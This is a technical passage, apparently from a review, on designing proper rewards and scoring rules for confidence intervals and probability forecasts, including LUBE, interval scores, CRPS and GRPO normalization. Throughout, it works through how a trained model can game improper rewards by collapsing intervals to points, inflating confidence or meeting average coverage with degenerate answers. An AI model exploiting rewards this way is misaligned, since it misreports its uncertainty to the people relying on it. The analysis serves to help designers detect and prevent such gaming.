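| The interval of a fixed width that is most likely to contain the truth | Yes, with the hit-only reward and essentially no other |
| The shortest interval with at least 90% probability | No, for many realistic sets of beliefs |
| Any interval with 90% probability and no excess | No |

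An example adapted from their paper shows why the shortest interval fails. Suppose the designer asks for the shortest 80% interval. Agent A spreads 80% of its belief evenly between 0 and 1 and the rest evenly between 2 and 5, so its honest answer is 0 to 1. Agent B spreads 80% evenly between 0 and 2 and the rest evenly between 2 and 5, so its honest answer is 0 to 2. A third agent is 99% sure that A is right and 1% sure that B is. It gives the range from 0 to 1 a probability of 79.6%, just under 80%, so its honest answer is 0 to 2, the same as B's.

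No score can reproduce that jump. If a score makes A strictly prefer the narrow interval, A's expected reward is higher for that interval than for the wide one. For each interval, the third agent's expected reward is 99% of A's plus 1% of B's. If the weight on A is high enough, whether 99% or something closer to 100%, the agent will also prefer the narrow interval, even though the honest answer is the wide one.

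The proof relies on beliefs with flat stretches or gaps. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether some score works for smoother sets of beliefs, such as mixtures of normal distributions. When a belief is symmetric with a single peak, its shortest 90% interval is the same as the one that leaves 5% on each side, so a score that elicits the latter also elicits the shortest interval.

The hit-only reward therefore works well if the designer fixes the width. An agent that must give a range exactly 10 meters wide, and earns 1 for a hit, does best by placing the range where it believes the answer is most likely to fall. The range shows where the agent thinks the answer is, but not how uncertain the agent is.

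*Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem* (2026) argues more generally that having many competing methods for constructing confidence intervals is less of a problem than it seems, because one method is best once the user defines the purpose precisely. For a reward, that means choosing the type of interval first and then a score that elicits it. A designer who wants 5% probability on each side of the interval can use the interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty proportional to how far the truth falls outside it.

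### Multiplying width by a coverage penalty

Engineers who forecast wind power and electricity demand have trained many neural networks directly on width and coverage. The best-known method, lower upper bound estimation (LUBE), has a network output the two ends of an interval and trains it to minimize the coverage width-based criterion. Kabir, Khosravi and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training*, give the original formula, which scores a whole batch of forecasts at once:

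loss = W × (1 + e^(50 × (target − coverage))) if coverage is below the target, and W otherwise.

W is the average width divided by the range of the data, and coverage is the share of intervals in the batch that contain the truth. With a target of 90%, the results look like this:

| Average width, as a share of the range | Coverage | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 91% | 0.30 |
| 0.29 | 89% | 0.77 |
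| 0.22 | 80% | 33 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |

The exponential penalty for low coverage is multiplied by the interval width, so however large the penalty is, a network that outputs a single point for every case has a loss of zero. This is the lowest possible loss when widths can't be negative. In the version without an absolute value around the width, a network can get an even lower loss by putting the lower end of an interval above the upper end, which makes the width negative. A team reusing that formula should therefore also prevent crossing.

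In practice, some networks reached the zero-width solution. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, report that this happened occasionally, while Kabir and colleagues write that it happens frequently with the original method. The solution is hard to reach by small steps because the loss is enormous at widths just above zero. But LUBE's developers believed the method was incompatible with gradient descent, so teams trained it with search methods such as simulated annealing, which can make large jumps. Those jumps may explain how some networks reached zero width.

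Kabir and colleagues describe the criterion as controversial and credit Khosravi with resolving most of the dispute by adding the penalty to the width instead of multiplying the two. With this change, a batch of points in the example above has a loss of about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, so collapsing intervals to points is no longer advantageous. A later version also removes a jump in the loss at the target.

Pearce and colleagues proposed a different replacement loss, which averages the width of only the intervals that scored a hit and adds a penalty proportional to the square of any shortfall in coverage. They derived the penalty by treating the number of hits in a batch as a binomial count. On ten standard datasets, their method produced intervals about 10% narrower than those from the best earlier method, with coverage closer to the target. Dewolf and colleagues consider the new loss better founded than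 the original but still heuristic, with no theoretical guarantee. The comparison also used average width and average coverage, which the loss optimizes, so it cannot show whether individual intervals reflected the model's beliefs.

### Coverage averaged over a batch

All these losses measure coverage over a batch, so a network can reach the target on average without reaching it in each kind of case. Suppose a network forecasts wind speed on 95 calm days and 5 stormy ones. It can tell them apart, and its beliefs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 on calm days and 10 on stormy days. The table compares three ways to get 90% coverage overall.

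| | Calm days: width, coverage | Stormy days: width, coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 90% intervals | 3.3, 90% | 32.9, 90% | 4.8 |
| Smallest average width with 90% average coverage | 3.9, 95% | 0, 0% | 3.7 |
| Same width every day | 3.8, 94% | 3.8, 15% | 3.8 |

The second row shows the intervals favored by a loss based on average width and average coverage. Slightly wider intervals on calm days make up for the coverage lost by giving single points on stormy days, and the average width falls by 23%. This loss works like the hit-minus-width reward, because minimizing average width for a given average coverage trades hits against width at the same rate in every case. The best intervals therefore all stop at the same density, which here is 0.061. The density of the belief on a stormy day never exceeds 0.04, so the best interval is a single point.

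Kabir and colleagues describe this failure in networks trained on width and coverage alone, whose intervals often stay narrow and miss by a lot in critical situations, such as sudden rises or falls in demand. Their evidence is a rough sketch rather than a measurement, but it agrees in direction with the algebra.

They also describe an attempted fix by Zhang and colleagues that penalizes each miss by its distance, but only while average coverage is below the target. In the wind example, average coverage is exactly on target, so the points on stormy days incur no penalty.

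*Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks* (Park, Song and Lim, 2026) uses a loss that avoids that mistake. The loss adds the squared error in average coverage, the average miss distance, and a weight times the average width. Together, the last two terms are a rescaled interval score for a coverage of 1 minus twice the weight. With a weight of 0.05, they favor honest 90% intervals for each case when beliefs are symmetric, and the coverage term favors the same intervals if the batch is large. With a weight of 0.2, they favor 60% intervals, and the coverage term pushes average coverage back up without ensuring that each interval widens by the right amount. Anyone using this loss should therefore set the weight to half the allowed miss rate rather than tune it for narrow intervals.

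Small batches create the opposite incentive, to make intervals too wide. If a network gives calibrated 90% intervals for 100 independent cases, its coverage falls below 90% by chance in about 42% of batches. Pearce and colleagues' loss penalizes shortfalls in coverage and ignores excess, so it penalizes a calibrated network fairly often. Widening every interval a little reduces this penalty.

Correcting the intervals after training may not help with hard cases. Conformal prediction holds back some data, measures how far the model's predictions were from the truth, and sets the width so that the required share would have been hits. Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) stress in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* that the method's coverage guarantee holds on average over the test set. When the method starts from a plain point prediction, it uses one width for every case, as in the last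 row of the table. Their framework starts from a model that already separates easy cases from hard ones, so its intervals adapt. An auditor can check for the problem by measuring coverage separately on calm and stormy days, or on other groups that differ in difficulty.

### A reward with six parts

In *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?*, Ye, Gong and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train TabCon, which takes a table of data and produces confidence intervals for the average outcome at new input values, called query points. Its reward combines most of the ideas above. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) points out that confidence intervals are harder to calibrate than forecasts because nobody observes the true average in ordinary use. TabCon trains on simulated data, so the grader knows that average.

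The system has three networks that estimate how far off a prediction is likely to be. One is general, and the other two specialize in data where its intervals tend to be too narrow or too wide. Supervised learning trains all three with the log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score for a whole distribution over a number. Reinforcement learning then trains only a router, which decides how to mix the networks' outputs for each dataset.

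The router's reward has six parts, each with its own weight. Several compare the mixed intervals with those of the general network.

| Part | What it does | What would maximize it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Rewards intervals shorter than the general network's | Zero width |
| Interval score | Rewards a better interval score than the general network's, over several coverage levels | Nearly honest intervals, if there are many query points |
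| Coverage | Penalizes a share of hits too far above or below the target | The right average coverage, however the hits are distributed |
| Tail balance | Penalizes misses on each side of the interval | Unlimited width |
| Severe undercoverage | Adds a penalty when coverage on a dataset is far too low | Unlimited width |
| Excess width | Penalizes widening beyond an allowance of 0%, 3% or 25%, depending on the dataset's complexity | Any width within the allowance |

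Only the interval score is proper to begin with, and the reward makes it slightly improper by dividing the mixed intervals' score by the general network's score on the same true values. When the truth falls far from the general network's interval, the divisor is large and the case counts for less. Like the outcome-dependent weights discussed earlier, this makes surprises look rarer than they are. With one query point, one coverage level, a normal belief and a general network that gives accurate 90% intervals, the best interval under this ratio has a true coverage of about 85%. The standard test tasks have between 32 and 256 query points, and averaging over more points makes the divisor steadier and the distortion smaller. Subtracting the general network's score instead of dividing by it would keep the interval score proper.

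The coverage part is improper even though it penalizes errors in both directions. With a 90% target and a multiple of ten query points, an agent can get exactly 90% coverage every time by giving unlimited intervals on nine-tenths of the points and single values on the rest. An agent that reports honest intervals scores lower because its coverage sometimes falls outside the tolerance by chance. The tail-balance part is meant to catch misses that fall mostly on one side, but its formula has no floor at zero, so it keeps rewarding fewer misses after both sides are within their limits.

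The sum is improper as well. Suppose the intervals are honest and cover many query points, with coverage well inside the tolerance. Narrowing them a little raises the length reward in proportion to the change. It barely affects the interval score, which is almost flat near its best value, and leaves the coverage and severe-undercoverage penalties unchanged. Only the tail-balance term counters the gain from narrowing, and the two effects cancel only if their weights happen to match. Some penalty weights adjust during training to discourage persistent violations, which helps average coverage but doesn't make each interval honest.

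TabCon's design limits the harm this reward can do. Its router can only mix networks that already learned from proper scores, so it can't output a point or an unlimited interval. The same reward would be much riskier with a language model that writes its own interval, because the model has no such limits.

The full system's 95% intervals had average coverage between 95.3% and 96.5% in four groups of tests. The general network alone also came close to the target on average, but it clearly undercovered or overcovered on several individual kinds of data. The full system reduced those errors, and its coverage stayed above 94% on each of ten deliberately difficult kinds. Ye and colleagues' results for separate kinds of data are better evidence than the overall averages. Each figure is still an average over query points, so intervals that are too wide at easy points could offset intervals that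 are too narrow at hard ones.

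## Interval scores, quantile losses and rewards for whole distributions

The interval score was the only proper term in TabCon's reward. It depends on how far outside the interval the truth falls, unlike a reward that only counts hits and width. It is the sum of two simpler losses, one for each end of the interval. Each loss is lowest, on average, when the agent reports a chosen quantile of its belief. The 5% quantile, for example, is the value that the agent believes the truth has a 5% chance of falling below.

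### The quantile loss

Suppose a designer wants the 95% quantile of an agent's belief about the length of a bridge. The quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, charges 0.95 for each meter by which the report is too low and 0.05 for each meter by which it is too high. For a quantile level τ, a report r and a true value y, the loss is

τ(y − r) if y is above r, and (1 − τ)(r − y) if y is below r.

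*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) credits the quantile loss to Koenker and Bassett (1978). It uses a version with τ = 0.98 to estimate how well the best language models perform at each level of training compute. Squared error would estimate average performance instead.

To find the best report, suppose the agent raises r by a small distance d. If the truth is above r, the loss falls by τd, and if it is below, the loss rises by (1 − τ)d. Let F(r) be the agent's probability that the truth is below r. The expected change in loss is then

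(1 − τ)F(r)d − τ(1 − F(r))d = (F(r) − τ)d.

This is negative when F(r) is less than τ, so the agent should raise its report, and positive when F(r) is greater than τ, so the agent should lower it. The expected loss is lowest when F(r) = τ, where r is the quantile the designer asked for. At τ = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error, and the best report is the median.

### From two quantiles to an interval

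A 90% interval with 5% of the belief on each side runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, so the designer can add the quantile losses for those two levels. If the truth is inside the interval, the two losses come to 0.05 times the width. If it is outside, they come to 0.05 times the width plus the distance of the miss. Multiplying by 20 gives the interval score for a 90% interval:

width + 20 × distance of the miss.

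For an interval meant to miss with probability α, the multiplier is 2/α, which is 20 for a 90% interval. A 90% interval from 95 to 105 meters scores 10 if the bridge is 102 meters long. If the bridge is 107 meters long, the same interval scores 10 + 20 × 2 = 50. An interval from 90 to 110 meters scores 20 in both cases.

If the agent's belief is a normal distribution with a mean of 100 meters and a standard deviation of 3, it expects the following scores for intervals centered on 100. Lower scores are better.

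| True coverage of the stated interval | Width (m) | Expected miss penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 17.9 | 21.9 |
| 80% | 7.7 | 5.7 | 13.4 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 2.5 | 12.4 |
| 95% | 11.8 | 1.1 | 12.9 |
| 98% | 14.0 | 0.4 | 14.4 |

The honest interval is best, but the 95% interval costs only 0.5 more.

The agent cannot change the length of the bridge, so it gains nothing by answering badly on purpose. This score therefore needs no added reward for correctness.

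Brehmer and Gneiting also prove that the interval score is the only standard choice that treats misses above and below the interval alike and stays the same when the interval and the true value shift by the same amount. Their result counts scores as the same if they differ only in ways that don't affect which report is best.

### Changing the penalty for a miss

Suppose a programmer replaces 2/α with some other number, κ. Moving one end outward by a distance d adds d to the width. It saves κd whenever the truth lies beyond that end. The agent therefore does best to stop where the probability beyond each end is 1/κ, which gives a coverage of

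1 − 2/κ.

With κ = 20, the agent's best interval has 90% coverage. With κ = 4, it has 50% coverage, even if the prompt asks for 90% and the software labels the result "90%". At κ = 2 or below, the best interval is a single point, the median.

Simple mistakes can produce the wrong κ. Writing 1/α instead of 2/α gives κ = 10 and trains the agent to report 80% intervals. Passing the confidence level, 0.9, to a function that expects α gives κ of about 2.2 and trains it to report 10% intervals. If the prompts ask for different confidence levels but κ stays at 20, the agent's best response is always a 90% interval, so it learns to ignore the level in the prompt.

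Designers may want to cap the penalty because a single very bad forecast can outweigh hundreds of good ones, but a cap can make the score improper. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that this happened when the organizers of the US influenza forecasting competition cut off the log score at −10.

Suppose the penalty in the 90% interval score is capped at 10, which it reaches when the truth is half a meter outside the interval. The best intervals for normally distributed beliefs are then as follows.

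| Standard deviation of belief (m) | Width of honest interval | Width of best interval | Coverage of best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 89% |
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 85% |
| 2 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 71% |
| 3 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 13.2 | 0 | 0% |

Once a miss reaches the cap, missing by more adds no further penalty, so an uncertain agent scores better by reporting a narrow interval that may miss than by reporting a wide one. This is nearly the same incentive as in the hit-minus-width reward. The agent's best interval collapses to a point when the standard deviation reaches about 0.4 times the cap, so a higher cap raises this threshold but doesn't remove it.

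### Answers of very different sizes

If a set of questions includes both the number of goals in a match and the population of a country, the population questions will dominate the average of the raw interval scores. A designer may be tempted to correct this by dividing each score by the true value, as the absolute percentage error does for single-number forecasts. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) reports that businesses use that error very widely, probably because they mostly forecast quantities that cannot be negative, such as demand and sales.

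Dividing by the true value, y, makes the score improper. This is the outcome weighting discussed earlier, with a weight of 1/y, so errors count for less when y is large. The agent scores best by reporting as if large values were less likely than it believes.

Suppose the logarithm of the answer y has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the median answer is 100. The honest 90% interval runs from 19 to 518. Weighting this belief by 1/y multiplies every quantile by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The interval with the best expected score therefore runs from 7 to 191, which is 37% as wide as the honest one. It contains the truth 74% of the time, and when it misses, the truth is nearly always above it. Under the absolute percentage error, the best single forecast for the same belief would be 37 instead of 100.

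The multiplier is e^(−s²), where s is the standard deviation on the log scale. It is 0.99 when s is 0.1, so a test on easy questions might not reveal the problem. Dividing by a number fixed before the forecast, such as last year's value, keeps the score proper, because neither the report nor the outcome can change the divisor.

Another solution is to take logarithms of the two ends and the true value, then compute the interval score as usual. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of values, so the probability beyond each end stays the same, and the agent still does best to leave 5% on each side. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) proves this for its own log-scale score by setting the score's slope to zero, as in the derivation above.

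The argument depends on the designer asking for quantiles. If the designer asked for the mean and scored the report by squared error on logarithms, the best report in the example would be 100, although the mean of the belief is about 165.

A log scale also makes the score independent of units, since switching from meters to centimeters adds the same constant to every logarithm. But it works only for positive numbers, and it changes which dishonest or mistaken intervals score worst. If the true value is 100, an interval from 10 to 90 has a raw score of 280 and one from 110 to 200 has a raw score of 290. On a log scale the scores are 4.3 and 2.5, so the second interval is now better. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) shows similar reversals for the CRPS, the score for whole distributions that helped train TabCon's networks. The log score avoids these reversals because a smooth change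 of scale doesn't alter the differences between forecasts' scores.

Brehmer and Gneiting's family of proper scores allows any increasing scale, including a bounded one. For positive quantities, a designer could replace every value v with v/(v + 100) before computing the 90% interval score. No forecast could then score worse than 20, which would limit the penalty as the cap was meant to, and the honest interval would still have the best expected score.

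*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) compares forecasting systems only within each question, which avoids having to choose a scale. That works for a leaderboard, but a reward for beating rivals could encourage gambling.

### A scoring rule made for people

People who practice forecasting can find a proper interval score discouraging. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, describes the rules behind Calibrate Your Judgment, an app in which users answer thousands of questions and see a score after each one. He had several complaints about the standard interval scores, based on tests with users:

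- One terrible forecast can wipe out a long record of good ones.
- A user who admits to knowing nothing, by giving an enormous interval, loses a huge number of points when zero would seem fair.
- A hit can lose points and a miss can gain them.
- A truth at the very edge of the interval earns as much as one in the middle.
- Scores for intervals at different confidence levels are hard to compare.

His replacement gives up to 10 points when the interval contains the true value, with more for a narrower interval and for a true value closer to its center. The score falls to zero at the edges and becomes negative outside them. As the interval grows without limit, the score for a correct interval approaches zero. The app widens the interval slightly before scoring, so a true value exactly on the edge earns some points. It also limits the loss on any question to 57.27 points, the most a user can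 lose on a true-or-false question, where confidence cannot exceed 99%. One version of the rule uses ordinary distances and another uses orders of magnitude.

Greenberg acknowledges that neither version is proper. They mostly encourage users to hedge by stating intervals that are too wide. If a user's belief about a date is normal with a standard deviation of 10 years, the honest 90% interval is 33 years wide. Under the app's settings for ordinary distances, that interval earns about 5.2 points on average, while one about 50 years wide earns 5.6 and contains the truth 99% of the time. Wide intervals do well because they lose few points for their width and the truth falls closer to the center relative to that width.

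A gain of 0.4 points may be too small for people to notice, and the app also shows users how often they are right at each confidence level. A reinforcement learning algorithm that received only the points would lack this correction. Some of the paper's abbreviated formulas omit a factor, so anyone reusing the rule will need the full ones.

A proper score can address some of these complaints but not all. A bounded scale prevents ruinous losses. But a proper score cannot give extra credit when the truth falls near the middle of the interval, because Brehmer and Gneiting show that essentially every strictly proper score for this kind of interval is a sum of two quantile scores. In such a sum, the truth's position inside the interval cannot interact with the endpoints the user chose. The complaint about gaining and losing points matters less for a language model, because adding a constant to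 every reward has no effect under GRPO.

### Scoring a whole distribution

An interval describes two quantiles, but an agent can also report a full distribution. The CRPS treats the distribution as a forecast for a long series of yes-or-no questions: is the value at most 1, at most 2, and so on for every threshold z. It adds up the Brier scores for all of them:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

F(z) is the stated probability that the value y is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. An honest probability minimizes the expected Brier score at each threshold z, so the honest distribution minimizes the expected total over all thresholds.

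The CRPS is also twice the average quantile loss over all quantile levels. *SPECTRA* (2026), an energy forecasting system, uses this relation to approximate the CRPS from a limited set of quantiles. *Evolving with Open Worlds* requires seven quantiles and combines a median error with three interval scores into a weighted interval score, which equals twice the average of the seven quantile losses. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes that this score approaches the CRPS as the number of intervals grows. It also warns that the CRPS, unlike the log score, can be lenient towards extreme errors.

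*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) explains that the CRPS equals the absolute error when the agent reports a single number with no spread. The paper describes the CRPS as a loss, but its formula for a normal distribution has the sign of a reward, so minimizing it as printed would train the agent to make the worst possible forecasts.

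When a language model answers the same numerical question several times, its answers form a distribution too. Their CRPS is their average distance from the truth minus half the average distance between two independent answers. Subtracting the second term keeps the score from favoring answers that are less spread out than the model's actual uncertainty.

Squared error on individual answers has no such protection. If X is a sampled answer and Y is the true value, drawn independently from the agent's belief, the expected squared error is

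variance of Y + variance of X + (mean of X − mean of Y)².

Under squared error, the agent does best to give the mean every time, because it cannot change the variance of Y. Suppose Y is equally likely to be 0 or 10. Always answering 5 has an expected squared error of 25, while answering 0 half the time and 10 half the time has an expected squared error of 50. The expected CRPS, for which lower is also better, is 5 for the constant answer and 2.5 for the honest mixture.

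### CRPS rewards in training

In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) use this score to train language models to predict numbers. Their method, Distribution-Aware Reward (DAR), samples 12 answers to each question and scores them as a set. It then credits each answer with the difference between the set's scores with and without that answer.

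In their example, the true value is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. The answer 8 has the largest squared error. DAR's formula gives 4 and 8 a reward of 0.36 each and 3 only 0.11, because 8 is the only answer above the true value and 3 adds little to what 4 already provides.

They trained Qwen3-4B on five datasets to predict how fast code runs, how much memory it uses and three properties of molecules. The average error in the coverage of 90% intervals was 0.03 with DAR, 0.15 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.42 with a squared-error reward. An error of 0.42 can only come from intervals that miss far too often, which fits the algebra. DAR's predictions were also better. For code speed, their rank correlation with the true values was 0.66, compared with 0.60 for squared error.

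These coverage figures were measured after a correction rescaled each method's spread, so they don't show that the model's raw samples were calibrated. The CRPS may not explain the whole gain in accuracy. When the researchers added a separate numerical output to the model and trained it with a CRPS loss, the rank correlation for code speed was only 0.58.

DAR's formula also has a small flaw. When it averages the distances between samples, it includes the zero distance between each sample and itself, which shrinks the reward for spread by one twelfth. A model that maximized the formula exactly would sample only from the middle 11/12 of its belief, so the central 90% of its samples would contain the truth only 82.5% of the time.

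Dividing the sum of distances by K(K − 1) instead of K², where K is the number of samples, removes the distortion. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) does this when it evaluates sets of 25 forecasts. *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (2026) reports a "fair" CRPS for a weather model that produces eight forecasts at a time. Adapting the model with a one-day CRPS objective lowered that score from 0.0602 to 0.0582 for one-day forecasts and from 0.2476 to 0.2436 for 15-day forecasts.

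A language model can also write out its distribution. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models forecast how much faster a new GPU kernel would run than a reference version. A kernel is a low-level program for a graphics processor. The models gave probabilities for eight ranges of speedup. Testing thousands of kernels is slow, and a search program could use these forecasts to test the most promising ones first.

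The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, with three rewards. The first gave 1 if the range with the highest stated probability was right. The other two combined this with a Brier or CRPS reward for the full distribution. Both combinations are strictly proper, since an honest distribution also gives the best chance of naming the right range. The table shows changes from the untrained model. "Speedup recovered" measures how close the search comes to the fastest available kernel when it tests only the model's top choices.

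| Reward | ECE | Speedup recovered (percentage points) | Average error in predicted speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right range only | −0.031 | −1.29 | +0.118 |
| Right range and CRPS | −0.025 | −1.05 | +0.100 |
| Right range and Brier | −0.106 | +2.06 | +0.130 |

The untrained model had an ECE of 0.441, so even the Brier reward left it badly calibrated. Khan and colleagues had expected the CRPS to do better because it gives partial credit for near misses. Their CRPS reward may have been too weak compared with the reward for naming the right range. They divide the CRPS by seven, so moving a given amount of probability to a neighboring range lowers the reward by one seventh as much as under their Brier reward. The differences in speedup recovered are also small, given that the untrained model's score had a standard deviation of 3.85 points across three repeats.

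### How well language models' intervals do

Epstein and colleagues tested language models on FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from Science Olympiad contests, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models gave intervals in whole powers of ten. Across several models, intervals meant to contain the truth 99% of the time did so only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the truth 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90%, 59% when it asked for 95% and 64% when it asked for 99%.

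Widening the intervals with conformal prediction brought coverage close to the target and lowered the average interval score of three models at the 99% level from about 293 to 119. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model draws on only part of its full belief in each attempt and treats that part as the whole. This would explain why coverage levels off, but it remains a hypothesis.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 numerical questions about events in the news and scored their intervals on a log scale. When models could search older articles with a tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90% intervals contained the answer 79.1% of the time, the highest coverage of any model. GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. Most models had coverage above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10 but below 65% when it was over 100,000.

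GPT-5.4's coverage was 68.2% when the prompt did not specify a confidence level, which shows that coverage depends partly on the wording of the request. The figure is not in itself a calibration error, because the prompt did not ask for 90%.

The third benchmark, Ghosh and Devarakonda's *FinBench* (2026), asks for 80% intervals for stock returns within a trading day. Its pilot reports coverage of 81% to 83%, close to the target, but includes only 33 forecasts for three stocks on one day. Some of the figures also cannot be simple hit rates, since three forecasts can have a coverage of 67% or 100%, for example, but not 83%. Ghosh and Devarakonda present the pilot only as a check that their software works.

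FermiEval and QuantSightBench give good evidence that the models they tested state intervals that are too narrow. Neither shows that an improper interval reward was the cause, because neither study trained a model or compared rewards. The models may have held beliefs that were too narrow, or failed to turn sound beliefs into quantiles. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their log-scale score as a reward in reinforcement learning, but did not test this. Training copies of one model with different miss penalties, such as κ = 4 and κ = 20, would show how much of the width comes from the reward.

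## How the training algorithm can undo a proper reward

Training code processes a score before using it to update the model. A typical job limits extreme probabilities, computes the score, adds a penalty for unreadable output, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It may also penalize the model for drifting from its starting version. The paper test on f and g covers only the scoring formula. Most of the other steps barely change the best report, but dividing by the standard deviation can push it to 0 or 1. Subtracting the mean can have a similar effect when the rewards in a group depend on one another.

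### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose a model forecasts whether it will rain tomorrow, and GRPO samples several forecasts for the same day. Every forecast in the group faces the same outcome. If it rains, the rewards are the values of f(c) for the stated probabilities, and they have some standard deviation, σ₁. If it stays dry, the rewards are the values of g(c), with standard deviation σ₀. GRPO divides by σ₁ in the first case and by σ₀ in the second, so the average advantage of a report c is roughly

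p × (f(c) − mean of f)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (g(c) − mean of g)/σ₀.

The means are the same for every report and don't affect which one is best. This leaves a proper score multiplied by 1/σ₁ when the event happens and by 1/σ₀ when it doesn't. By the outcome-weighting rule, the best report is

(p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

For a belief of 0.7 and standard deviations of 0.5 on rainy days and 1 on dry days, this is 1.4/(1.4 + 0.3), or about 0.82. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rainy days more weight because their rewards vary less, so the agent does best by reporting a higher chance of rain than it believes.

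The earlier example of four samples scored by the negative Brier score shows the same effect. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.057 if the answer is right and 0.168 if it is wrong. For a belief of 0.7, the average advantages are:

| Stated confidence | Mean subtracted | Mean subtracted, then divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
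| 0.9 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Without the division, 0.7 gains most and 0.9 loses. With it, 0.9 gains most, and training makes the honest report slightly less likely.

The distortion then feeds on itself, because the standard deviations depend on what the model currently reports. Under a smooth, strictly proper reward, f has slope w(c) × (1 − c) and g has slope −w(c) × c. If the sampled reports cluster tightly around c, σ₁ is therefore proportional to 1 − c and σ₀ to c. Putting these into the formula gives

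best odds = believed odds × odds currently stated.

If an agent assigns a probability of 0.7 and its reports are around 0.7, its best report is now 0.84. Once its reports cluster around 0.84, the best report rises to 0.93, and then to 0.97. Eventually the agent gives the highest allowed report for any belief above 0.5 and the lowest for any belief below 0.5.

In a tight cluster, the division cancels the slopes that distinguish one proper score from another, so choosing the log score over the Brier score gives no protection. The remaining reward rises linearly with confidence when the answer is right and falls at the same rate when it is wrong. It has the same best reports as the linear score.

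The algebra is simplest for forecasts of a fixed event. When a model also chooses its answer, one group can contain both correct and wrong answers, and their rewards are then divided by the same standard deviation. The problem remains in groups whose answers are all correct. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, about 6% of groups of eight will be all correct, and almost none will be all wrong. The rewards in an all-correct group differ only through the stated confidence, so their standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies the push towards certainty. Damani et al. and Tan et al. avoided this problem by leaving out the division.

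### Experiments with random outcomes

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested the effect with the log score. They first simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own randomly chosen rate of "yes". A minimal model chose a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 to report for each question. The model had one adjustable setting for each combination of category and reported probability.

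Qwen3-4B was then trained on data from real experiments that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of individual genes. The model had to state the probability that reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in the cell. The test set contained only genes not seen in training.

The experiment compared GRPO, with and without division by the group's standard deviation, with two algorithms that don't use this division. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a second network to predict the reward, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the other samples in the group. Separation in the table is the probability that a "yes" case received a higher forecast than a "no" case.

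| Algorithm | Simulation: ECE | Separation | Accuracy | CRISPR: ECE | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

In the simulation, ordinary GRPO pushed the predicted probability for every category to 0.01 if its true rate was below one half and to 0.99 if it was above. When true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rounding produces an ECE of about 0.24, almost exactly the measured value.

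Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a forecast falls, and the division exaggerates forecasts without changing their side. A team that tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. Separation fell because a model that states only two values can no longer rank a 60% case below a 90% one.

The CRISPR figure for ordinary GRPO shows the direction of training but probably overstates the harm a team would see if it stopped early. Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint with the best validation reward for the other three algorithms. They used the same late step for ordinary GRPO, although its validation reward had started to fall much earlier.

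Subtracting the group's mean reward is harmless here because it shrinks the average update without changing its direction. The mean includes the sample's own reward, so for a group of G samples, subtracting it multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G. With four samples, the update is three quarters of its full size.

### More than two outcomes

Ye and colleagues, who trained the forecasting agent AlphaBet, extended the analysis to questions with many possible outcomes. In large groups, the division replaces the belief in each outcome with a new value, found by dividing that belief by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs and then rescaling so that the values total 1. (The code adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) This sharpens the forecast if likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations, but it can also flatten the forecast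 or move probability between outcomes.

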